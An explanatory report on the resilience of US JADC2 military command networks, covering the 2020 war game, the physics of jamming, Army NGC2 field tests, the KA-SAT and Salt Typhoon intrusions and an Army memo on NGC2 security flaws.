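# Resilience of JADC2 networks against jamming, cyberattack and adversarial AI

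## What is JADC2, and how did planning for network loss shape it?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Department of Defense's concept for linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services through shared data and artificial intelligence. The department set out the concept's goals in 2019. In 2023 it added "Combined" to the name to include allies, so recent documents use the abbreviation CJADC2. Command and control, a far older idea, is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and systems this needs. Choosing a target and deciding what to strike it with is one of its many tasks.

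The case for JADC2 starts with the separate tactical networks that each service built for itself. Hoehn (2022) explained to Congress in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* that an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one. Analysts in operations centres therefore read data off several screens and type it by hand into another system. This is usually called the "swivel chair" approach, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the congressional Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials fear it is too slow. Commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but a future war might leave them only hours, minutes or even seconds.

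JADC2's early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon has since described JADC2 more loosely, as a way to make better decisions and pass them on.

### One target, from sensor to weapon

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into three functions: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked under trees. Sensing includes both filming the launcher and sending the video, along with satellite images and other reports, to people and software that can use it.

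AI was involved almost from the start. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software pick out objects in surveillance footage, because people who watch screens all day get tired and miss things. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many data feeds on one map. In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, turned an object on the screen into a "detection" with three mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

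To make sense of the launcher, the force combines that detection with everything else it knows about the enemy and its own nearby units. Software then proposes courses of action and recommends a weapon. Pentagon officials compare this step to Uber, whose algorithm pairs a rider with a driver by distance and travel time. Hoehn wrote that the JADC2 algorithm would pair a target with the best available weapon, which might be a missile or a cyber or electronic attack.

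Acting means making a decision and getting it to whoever must carry it out. The commander picks an option, an order goes to a ship or an artillery battery, and sensors are used to check the result. DefenseScoop reports that Maven has cut the time between sensor and shooter from hours to minutes or less. The US military says it intends to keep humans involved throughout. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran.

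An enemy could try to protect the launcher in three ways. The first is to cut the links, for instance by jamming, which means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out the intended signal, and the video never arrives or the order never leaves. The second is to enter the systems that store and process the data, and steal, alter or delete what is there. The third is to leave the network alone and mislead the AI into classifying the launcher as a lorry, either by corrupting the data from which a model learns (data poisoning) or by showing the finished model something designed to cause an error (an adversarial input). A commander would notice the loss of the video but might not notice that the software had misidentified the launcher.

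Resilience here means the ability to keep commanding forces while the network is under attack, even if less well, and to recover afterwards. A network is degraded when its links are slow, intermittent or cut, whether or not an enemy caused it.

### A concept with many owners

In January 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense chartered a Cross-Functional Team to coordinate JADC2. A deputy director from the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, co-chairs it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley now heads. Its members come from the services, the defence agencies and the combatant commands, the eleven headquarters that run military operations. The team looks for gaps, writes frameworks and recommends where money should go.

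Most of the buying happens outside the JADC2 team. The Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army has Project Convergence, and the Navy has Project Overmatch. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, worked with Pentagon researchers on a prototype targeting network called the Joint Fires Network. According to GAO's summary of the team's briefings, JADC2 is neither an acquisition programme with an established cost and schedule nor a concept with a single end state. The department requested over $1.4 billion for JADC2 activities in fiscal 2025.

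JADC2's resilience is hard to assess because testers can examine only one programme or exercise at a time. They cannot put JADC2 as a whole on a test range and jam it, as they could a radio. A good result for the Navy's network is also little evidence of how well the Army's would hold up.

### The October 2020 war game

JADC2 already had its goals and its coordinating team when the Joint Staff lost a war game that changed how planners thought about networks. The game tested a draft of the Joint Warfighting Concept, which described how all the services would fight a major war together around 2030. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had ordered the draft after an earlier game in 2019, with China's military as the opponent. According to *The Long Pivot* (Blythe, 2025), a history by a senior historian in the Joint History and Research Office, the staff's force-development directorate based the draft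 largely on its work for "Theories of Victory", a 2019 Pentagon study of strategies for a war with China.

The test came in October 2020 at the annual Global Integrated Wargame, called Global Hunter that year, which had fewer players than usual because of COVID-19. The game was classified, so most of what the public knows comes from a July 2021 speech to a defence industry audience by General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. "Without overstating the issue, it failed miserably", Hyten said. He said the red team, which played the enemy, had studied American habits for twenty years and "just ran rings around us".

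Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* has the fullest account of the speech. In one scenario, a battle for Taiwan, the American blue team lost access to its networks almost immediately. Hyten traced the defeat to two habits. US forces gathered ships and aircraft so they could support one another, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. They also assumed that information would be everywhere, as it had been since the first Gulf War, and Hyten asked, "What happens if right from the beginning that information is not available?"

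The game is good evidence that this particular plan failed without its network, but much weaker evidence of how likely losing the network would be in a real war. Hyten was promoting a new concept and had an interest in describing the old one as hopeless. His speech, as reported, did not explain how the red team took the networks down, so it is unclear whether the weakness was jamming, intrusion or something else. Blythe attributes the defeat to shortcomings in the "Theories of Victory" work and does not single out the networks.

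It was still enough for the Joint Staff directorate to drop much of the earlier work and write a new approach called "Expanded Maneuver". Blythe describes its core as using all domains at once to create and exploit temporary superiority in one place. Hyten said US forces should occupy any area an adversary could move into, including in space and cyberspace, before the adversary got there. Forces would spread out to survive and concentrate only their fire, in what Hyten called a "virtual aggregation". General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the revised concept in March 2021.

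In July 2021 Hyten followed it with four directives, on contested logistics, joint fires, JADC2 and information advantage. These carried some authority because Hyten chaired the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, where the services' second-ranking officers review proposed equipment. Until then the council had mostly approved what the services proposed, and Blythe credits Hyten and Hyten's successor with making it push for what the warfighting concept required.

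Ships that fire together from hundreds of miles apart depend on long-range links more than ships in one formation do. Part of the response to losing a wargame without a network therefore increased dependence on the network. Hyten's stated goal for JADC2 was to be "fully connected to a combat cloud" that held all information, available at any time and place. This was partly for protection, since data that is not stored in one central location is harder to expose or hack.

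Although full connection was the goal, Hyten still expected units to fight through interruptions, in keeping with the lesson of October. Defense News reported another passage of the same speech, in which he described units that carry their orders and rules of engagement with them, "fight disconnected", then come up, rejoin the network long enough to exchange information, and go back into danger. In the reported remarks, he did not say how long a unit could stay cut off before its orders went out of date.

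### Resilience in the 2022 strategy

The March 2022 summary of the JADC2 strategy makes resilience one of six guiding principles. The Department of Defense assumes that future operations will take place in a degraded and contested electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radio and other frequencies that military links depend on.

Its technical remedy is to remove single points of failure, parts whose loss would stop the whole system, and to give forces several different means of communication. Its human remedy is mission command, in which a senior commander tells subordinates the aim and lets them choose the means, so that they can carry on when the links break or there is no time to ask. A captain who knows that the purpose is to keep a strait closed, rather than having only a list of coordinates, can respond to a surprise without calling headquarters. The department also wants commanders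 and staffs to train "aggressively" with sensing and communications "severely impacted or completely disabled", and with the enemy's intentions unclear, a condition that closely resembles the opening of the 2020 game.

The department also calls for pre-approved authorities, which are bundles of permissions agreed in advance that take effect when a specified event occurs. The summary presents them alongside the AI tools, as a way for human decisions to keep up with faster analysis. They could also help when communications fail, because a unit that already has permission to fire does not need a working link to request it, but the summary does not make this connection.

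Hyten's tension also appears in the same document's principles. One requires "universal and continuous" information sharing across the whole enterprise, and the AI is to draw on data that machines pull directly from the sensors. Another requires forces to manage with minimum guidance when much of that sharing has stopped. The department also says that its procedural and technical advances will improve the ability to operate on a degraded network, but it doesn't explain how. This is not obviously true, because software at a cut-off headquarters has only old data to work on. The summary also gives no targets, such as how many hours a headquarters should be able to function alone. If the department has set some, they may be in the implementation plan, parts of which are classified.

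Two months before the summary came out, Hoehn told Congress that some analysts questioned whether anyone could field a network that would connect sensors to shooters securely and reliably during heavy electronic warfare.

### From the 2024 requirements to the end of 2026

In February 2024 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable" version of JADC2 existed. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reported that it grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The digital and AI office runs these about every three months, with live data on operational networks. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, says methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. That is a real gain in volume, but the experiments' three focus areas are data sharing among commands, strikes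 across services and domains, and work with allies, and do not include fighting on after the network fails.

The Cross-Functional Team's Capstone Initial Capabilities Document, finished in October 2024, is the clearest statement of what JADC2 should do. Documents of this type identify gaps in military capabilities and propose ways to close them. GAO lists twelve functions from this one, in four groups.

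| Required capability | Functions |
|---|---|
| Awareness across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | Process and display data from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies; compare the people a force needs with the people it has; track targets persistently |
| Planning, including targeting | Fuse the actions of the joint force for decision-makers; generate and select courses of action; integrate plans with higher headquarters |
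| Direction of forces | Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement; decentralise execution through mission-type orders; monitor execution |
| Operations with allies and partners | Share data with them; include their forces in courses of action; inform and direct their commands |

The list retains mission command in its function on decentralised execution. None of the twelve functions mentions jamming or cyberattack, and several, such as persistent tracking and monitoring execution, are hard to perform without working links. The omission may mean little, because parts of the document are classified and requirements for protection may appear there or in the requirements for individual programmes. Still, a service that took its priorities from this list would find far more about sharing data than about losing access to it.

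In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment in JADC2 or measure progress towards its goals. Officials at several combatant commands could not say how their projects fitted into it. Some of them, along with Air Force officials, said the team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. GAO examined data sharing and management and did not test how well the networks withstand attack. Its finding still matters for resilience, which is one of the strategy's principles, because the department cannot track progress on resilience without a way to measure progress on its goals.

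GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a systematic effort to address obstacles such as over-classification. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the framework, replying that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would meet that need as it matured. GAO accepted that this could largely work, provided the process included clear guidance and a way to track progress.

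The changes that followed were mostly consolidation. On 1 October 2025 the Joint Fires Network passed from the Pentagon's research arm to an Air Force-led programme office. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (2026) confirms the date. The office draws staff from the Air Force, the Navy, the Defense Information Systems Agency and, to a lesser extent, the Army (Breaking Defense, 2025). Early in 2026 DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* described an internal plan to build a single command-and-control programme around Maven.

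On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. His memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, also called for an "Acceleration Plan" that would consider a single manager for all JADC2 work, with "clear accountability for results" (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). That comes close to what the auditors had asked for, but it is unclear whether it has happened. In August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", and did not directly clarify how far integration across the commands had progressed (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

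The military's use of Maven has far outpaced the paperwork. All the combatant commands now have the software, and it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The think tank CSIS estimates in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Army is meanwhile replacing its older network. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported in September that a corps at Fort Hood had become the first unit to replace the old network with the new prototype under a consolidated fielding process, after more than a year of experiments with two divisions.

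The Pentagon's budget emphasises shared command software. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion for the programme that pays for Maven and related software, compared with about $240 million the year before, and officials wrote of bringing command and control "onto a single pane of glass". A common screen need not be a single point of failure if its data and computing are spread across many places, but Maven depends on cloud computing, which a front-line unit with a poor connection may not be able to reach. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) describes a partial solution in the request, a browser-based command centre for "low-connectivity users at the tactical edge". It would cost $60 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, although the services pay for radios and other protective equipment from their own budgets.

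## What does jamming do to the network, and how can forces fight on?

A radio receiver picks up everything on its frequency and has to separate the intended signal from the rest. A jammer makes this harder by adding noise. It does nothing to the transmitter, so a headquarters can keep sending orders without knowing that nobody can hear them. Whether a message gets through depends on how strong the signal is compared with the jamming at the receiving antenna, and on how much data the sender is trying to transmit.

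### The arithmetic of a jammed link

In free space, with nothing in the way, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. If all the antennas are equally good at concentrating energy in the right direction (engineers call this gain), the contest at the receiver comes down to power and distance:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ sender power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

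Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times as strong and 20 dB a hundred times.

A receiver can recover a signal that is weaker than the jamming if the sender spreads it over a much wider band of frequencies than the data needs. The receiver knows the spreading pattern and uses it to gather the signal back together, while the jamming stays spread out. This advantage is called processing gain:

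processing gain = signal bandwidth ÷ data rate

In an invented example, a 100-watt sender is 100 km from the receiver and a 1,000-watt jammer is 200 km away. The jammer has ten times the power, but its distance cuts that advantage to a quarter, so the jamming arrives 2.5 times as strong as the signal, or 4 dB stronger. The signal occupies 10 MHz, and the receiver needs it to be 10 dB stronger than the jamming after processing.

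| Data rate | Processing gain | Left after 4 dB of jamming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 10 dB | 6 dB | Fails by 4 dB |
| 100 kbit/s | 20 dB | 16 dB | Works with 6 dB to spare |

A jammed network may still carry orders but not good live video. The fastest rate that works is 400 kbit/s, and good live video from a drone needs roughly 1 Mbit/s or more. At 100 kbit/s, a written order of a thousand characters takes less than a tenth of a second to send, and a one-megabyte photograph takes 80 seconds.

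The example assumes a clear path for both signals, a jammer that spreads its power evenly across the 10 MHz, and no other noise. In practice, the top rate could be higher if a hill blocked the jammer or a directional antenna pointed away from it. But if the same jammer came within 50 km of the receiver, the top rate would drop to 25 kbit/s, enough for text and compressed speech.

Resisting jamming can also add delay, because a sender may repeat a message or spread it over a longer period so that it survives bursts of jamming. Hoehn told Congress that radio designers must balance data rate, delay and resilience, and that putting one first may weaken the other two. JADC2 needs all three in different places. Its AI may need large amounts of data, while the datalinks that track a cruise missile need much less but need it quickly, since an old position is no use for aiming. Hoehn noted that 5G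 offers high capacity and short delays, but that it was unclear how well it would withstand enemy jamming. Hoehn also noted that a Pentagon research effort aimed for both resilience and high data rates but relied on satellites, which add delay.

### Why the Pacific makes satellites hard to avoid

Most radio links that carry a lot of data travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. The line of sight from an aircraft at 40,000 feet extends only about 240 miles (390 km) across the surface (Harrison 2021, *Battle Networks and the Future Force*). Guam is about 2,700 km from Taiwan. Shortwave radio can cover that distance by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, but it carries little data. To send more data that far, a force at sea needs satellites or a chain of relay aircraft, which an enemy can shoot down.

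Dougherty (2021) argued in *Confronting Chaos* that US forces came to depend heavily on satellites while fighting opponents who could not attack those satellites. China and Russia can attack them, and Harrison described the two countries' progress with weapons that jam, deceive or destroy satellites. Harrison also noted that the reversible methods may be hard to detect and easy to deny.

The usual reply is that a constellation of many satellites is much harder to disable than a few large ones, because the enemy has to attack more targets. Harrison's example is GPS, which normally has 30 to 32 satellites, although 24 are enough for continuous global coverage. If fewer than 24 remained, operators could move them so that gaps in coverage fell in less important places and times. Dougherty added a strategic reason for making satellites resist jamming. If jamming doesn't work, the enemy must either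 hold back or physically destroy satellites, which risks a wider war and creates debris that could hit its own satellites.

Adding satellites helps most against missiles. A jammer near a ship or a command post interferes with that unit's receiver however many satellites are overhead, although a narrow antenna beam reduces the interference. The satellites can also share a weakness on the ground, which adding more of them does not fix. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a hack disabled modems on the KA-SAT network, which parts of Ukraine's defence establishment used, most likely through a corrupted update, according to the Modern War Institute.

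### Five remedies and their costs

The Army has two projects to build a network that can withstand such attacks, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) gives the fullest public account of both. The short-term project, Command and Control Fix (C2 Fix), drew on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Army gave three divisions and part of a fourth a set of 19 mostly commercial technologies, including tethered drones that lift antennas to extend their range and kits that let different radios communicate. The long-term project, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and cloud computing), data, and the applications that soldiers use.

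Using several kinds of link forces an enemy to jam several systems at once. NGC2 combines private 5G, satellites and ground radio, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Army units plan for four levels of communication, known as PACE: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The drawback is that units have more equipment to buy, carry and learn, and the backups do much less. A soldier who loses the digital map may have only a noisy voice channel. Incompatible systems also need gateways to translate between them, and Hoehn warned that a gateway may not rebroadcast over the best-protected type of signal.

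Harrison wanted networks that split into smaller ones under attack and rejoin when they can, with AI helping to detect attacks and reconfigure the links. Lawrence reports that the equipment now going to III Armored Corps includes tools that manage traffic automatically. Automatic rerouting is much faster than a signals officer, but it cannot create capacity. If a satellite link fails and its traffic moves to a slow radio, something has to decide whether the fire mission or the map update goes first. Each relay is also another transmitter for an enemy to find.

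A unit with its own server can keep its maps and software running after it loses its connection to the cloud. Dougherty called for "tactical cloud storage" for this reason, and the Army intends NGC2's infrastructure to work with or without the cloud. But someone has to carry, power and cool the servers, and the stored data still becomes outdated while the unit is disconnected.

**Fewer transmissions.** In Ukraine, even a small radio signal can draw an attack by a drone or other weapon within minutes, according to Lawrence. Units can reduce this risk by transmitting less often and keeping the busiest transmitters well away from the front. But if units report less, headquarters and its AI have less information. Spreading out also makes the links longer and easier to jam. In the example above, doubling the distance between sender and receiver would use up the entire 6 dB margin at 100 kbit/s.

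Delegating authority in advance, as in the 2022 strategy, would require little equipment but make coordination considerably harder. Two units may strike the same target, or one may keep following a plan that headquarters has dropped. Dougherty thought a force should loosen control when it attacks large numbers of armoured vehicles amid heavy disruption, and keep control tight when it fires a hypersonic missile at a strategic target. He also observed that in war games each service's headquarters tends to fixate on its own battle once joint communications fail.

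### Strengthen the network, or plan to lose it?

Analysts disagree about which remedies should come first. Harrison wanted to protect the network with redundant paths, laser links that are hard to intercept, and sensors spread across satellites and aircraft. He argued that each extra sensor, weapon or communication path adds more than the one before, so performance improves faster than the network grows. If he is right, the losses may be steep too. A force that depends on having everything connected could lose much more than half its effectiveness when it loses half its links.

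In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called connecting every sensor with every shooter a "flawed goal". Clark and Patt (2021) asked the Pentagon to put "adaptability over connectivity". Clark and Patt (2022) wrote that the military had neither the time nor the money for universal interoperability. They wanted regional commanders to experiment with combining the forces they already had. Their article *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* compares good communications to good logistics, which give units what they need when they need it.

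Their approach still uses technology. Hoehn's summary of their work with another Hudson analyst describes AI that helps commanders make decisions and software that builds temporary networks around the data a particular mission needs. Hoehn considered such software immature, so their approach carries its own technical risk: the replacement network might not work when a commander's original network has collapsed.

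Dougherty, who helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, drew on the October 2020 war game. He thought the Pentagon should connect "enough sensors to enough shooters" and design for disruption from the start. JADC2 would become a confederation of small networks, each able to work alone. Short-range links are a sensible place to start, because halving the distance between sender and receiver strengthens the signal by 6 dB relative to the same jammer. Dougherty also wanted weapons that can work with "good enough" information about a target, which would mean buying either large numbers of cheaper munitions or munitions that can find targets on their own.

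According to a commentary published by CSIS, planners should expect command to collapse to the tactical unit and design for it. Metrick (2023) argued in *The Siren Song* that JADC2 is the kind of network China's military has prepared to attack.

In practice the two camps agree on a good deal. Harrison also wanted networks that split into smaller ones, and Dougherty also wanted new networks. They differ mainly over what the Pentagon should demand of them. Dougherty thought the programmes of 2021 put too much weight on constant, fast, long-distance connections, and that trying to combine these with resilience could make the programmes incoherent or too expensive. The physics of jamming supports his view that the two goals conflict, since a fixed band of frequencies can carry more data or resist more jamming, but not both. That trade-off doesn't show how much long-distance data a force can do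 without. A missile battery that fires beyond its own sensors' range still needs somebody to tell it where the target is, even if its commander has complete freedom to act.

### What happened when the Army jammed its own troops

The best public evidence comes from training. Visiting brigades at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, fight a full-time enemy force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment (Blackhorse). The regiment uses real jammers, from backpack models to copies of powerful Russian systems. Its officers described the results in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’’* (February 2026).

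They said they could not completely cut off a visiting brigade's communications. A new satellite upgrade for battalion headquarters and above was especially hard to jam, and smaller units could usually find a backup that worked. But messages between headquarters and lower units took longer, and commanders struggled without their digital maps. Because jamming disrupted their timing, brigades committed their forces piecemeal, and the regiment defeated them one at a time even though the brigades could still communicate.

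Colonel Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, attributed its resilience to its people. It has the same digital maps as other units, but it constantly sends information over all four levels of its PACE plan, and junior commanders at the front decide when to switch. That supports Dougherty's case for delegation, but the regiment has other advantages. It fights eight to ten simulated battles a year on ground it knows and has far more jammers and drones than a normal brigade, so it would probably win often under a more centralised system too. The account also relies on interviews with the winning side and gives no figures for how much decisions slowed.

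Only two divisions had NGC2 prototypes at that point, so most visiting brigades would have had older equipment. The Army's Test and Evaluation Command assessed NGC2 itself at an exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command found the transport layer resilient and effective, although the exercise had "not stressed [it] to the fullest capacity". The testers planned to next examine how the data layer and the cloud interact when links are degraded.

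A harder test followed in May at Ivy Mass, a 4th Infantry Division exercise in Colorado. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes a dozen powerful jammers, including the trailer-mounted MAMBA-E, which is based on intelligence about the latest threat. The opposing force had more success when it jammed the division only partly. Soldiers who completely lost a link switched on their detection equipment and looked for a jammer, but those whose link only slowed assumed something was broken and spent their time trying to fix it. As of May, NGC2's developers were still working on algorithms to tell a fault from an attack.

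The Army simulated some of the jamming. US rules prevented it from jamming GPS, so it used devices to reproduce the effect. For satellite and cellular links, it fitted a small box into a vehicle's communications cable to imitate jamming without transmitting anything. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, says the number of reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. That count measures how much practice soldiers got, not how well the network performed. The team also pointed out that destroying the nearest jammer doesn't end the problem, because others farther away still interfere, though more weakly.

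In late July the division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise. At Ivy Mass it had faced one of its own battalions, but here its opponent was Blackhorse, which simulates fighting an Army brigade every month, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out beforehand. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Joseph Welch, who is in charge of buying the Army's command systems, later said connections stayed strong under persistent attack and the force carried out more than 2,000 fire missions.

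Soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) gave a more mixed account. They praised the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI tools, but described fairly frequent connection problems and equipment that overheated. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Anduril, which leads work on the data layer, said one of its drones was connected to NGC2, but no soldier DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were on the network.

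Both accounts could be true, since a division can keep fighting while many of its links drop in and out. Without published figures for how much jamming Blackhorse used or how many messages arrived late, outsiders cannot tell how close the network came to failing. The simulated part of the exercise also modeled electronic and other non-explosive attacks incompletely, and the simulation team hoped to add a fuller model by the next experiment (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*).

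Combat is a harsher test, though its lessons mostly concern older and simpler networks. Harrison, drawing on a book by former Senate aide Chris Brose, described how Russian forces in Crimea in 2014 jammed the control links of Ukrainian drones and located troops who used their radios. The US Army now wants more of its training to resemble the war in Ukraine. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said it would look into bringing jamming to its ranges so that soldiers and companies could practise under those conditions, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*.

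### What NGC2 will cost, and when it will arrive

The Army tentatively plans to give NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule for which units would get the system in each year after 2027, and no estimate of the whole project's lifetime cost. The Army estimates that equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion, and an armoured division will probably cost more than an airborne one. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce a schedule and a cost estimate.

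For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $3.3 billion.

| Layer | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transport | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | $1,211 million |
| Applications | $215 million |
| Data | $140 million |

Almost nine-tenths of the money was for radios, satellite equipment, servers and other infrastructure. A funding shortage is therefore a resilience problem, because the Army can send software to more units fairly cheaply while they wait for the links and local servers. Welch told DefenseScoop that data and applications for higher headquarters were easier to provide than radios and computers for front-line units. A division that received the software first would depend on the new network before it had the equipment to protect that network. III Armored Corps is getting the transport and infrastructure layers first, which is safer, but I Corps, which covers the Pacific,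 was due to start with software.

Published funding figures for fiscal 2027 differ widely. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) puts the request at nearly $4 billion for development and delivery, while Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives $904 million for research, development and scaling. The smaller figure may leave out much of the hardware. I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout its force by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, told reporters in October that the pace depended on resources, which he said were not part of his job.

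## How could attackers break into the network, and what have tests found?

An intruder who gets into a network's software can stay there for months while working thousands of kilometres from the fighting, whereas jamming ends when somebody destroys the jammer or switches it off. JADC2 gives intruders more opportunities because it is designed to connect systems that used to be separate.

If an artillery system and an air-defence system are not connected, someone who breaks into one can damage only that one. A gateway that translates between them lets both use the same radar tracks, but it also gives an intruder a path from one to the other. The gateway normally has to decrypt a message to translate it, so whoever controls the gateway can read or change the traffic. Older systems may accept anything the gateway sends, because their designers assumed that only trusted equipment would connect.

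Shared data and cloud services can spread the damage further. If many applications draw on one pool of data, an account with too many permissions can expose all of it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the move to the cloud had concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. It also found that links between systems magnify the risk from a local flaw.

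An intruder may want to steal data, shut a system down or quietly alter what commanders see. Theft leaves the network working, so the victim may not notice it for a long time. A shutdown is obvious, and units can switch to their backups. Alteration is potentially the most dangerous, because a commander whose map puts a friendly battery five kilometres from its real position has no reason to stop using the map. It is also harder to do well, because the intruder must understand the data well enough to change it believably, and reports from other sensors may contradict the change.

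### Two real intrusions

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe from the KA-SAT satellite network. Viasat, the network's owner, said that March that the attackers had exploited a badly configured remote-access device, moved through the network's management section, and sent destructive commands to many modems at once. Early analysts had suspected a corrupted update. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia for the attack.

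The attack did not damage the satellite. The attackers used the operator's own tools for controlling its equipment. Any large network needs such tools, and so do JADC2's programmes. Viasat said the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly, who were on a separate part of the service.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024, according to a June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo that NBC News reported the following month. The group took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and data traffic between that state's network and its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. The stolen material could help the group break into those other networks, though the theft doesn't mean it broke into all of them.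 The National Guard Bureau confirmed the breach and said it had not prevented the Guard from carrying out its missions.

Neither attack was on a JADC2 targeting network, and the attackers are not known to have altered battlefield data in either case. The Guard breach still shows a risk of connecting headquarters, because one state's network held useful information about all the others.

### The Army's "very high risk" memo

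The clearest public account of security problems in a JADC2 programme concerns NGC2, the Army's new command network. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo on the prototype that Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. As the authorising official, Chiulli was responsible for judging whether the system's security risk was acceptable. Breaking Defense revealed the memo on 1 October, and Reuters published more of it two days later.

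Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access", according to the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, so an intruder who stole one soldier's login could have read classified information throughout the system. Because the system kept no log of what users did, investigators would have had little evidence of the intruder's actions.

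The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. These counts are hard to interpret because scanning tools often flag faults that an attacker cannot reach. The missing access controls were probably more serious, because they could have let an attacker use a single flaw to gain access to everything.

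Chiulli blamed both the code and an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to the memo quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril had boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which may be true, but the criticism was of the system as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Pomerleau reported that the Army said it had by then mitigated several of the risks.

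It is much better to find such problems in a prototype than in a war, and Garciga's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Access control and logging are basic parts of a design, and they are harder to add once dozens of applications depend on that design.

By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Over the previous year, Army Cyber Command had assessed NGC2's defences alongside the system's tests. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised.

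That suggests the Army can now see much more of what its software is doing. But with automatic isolation, an enemy who makes a healthy application look suspicious may cause the defences to switch off a tool that soldiers need.

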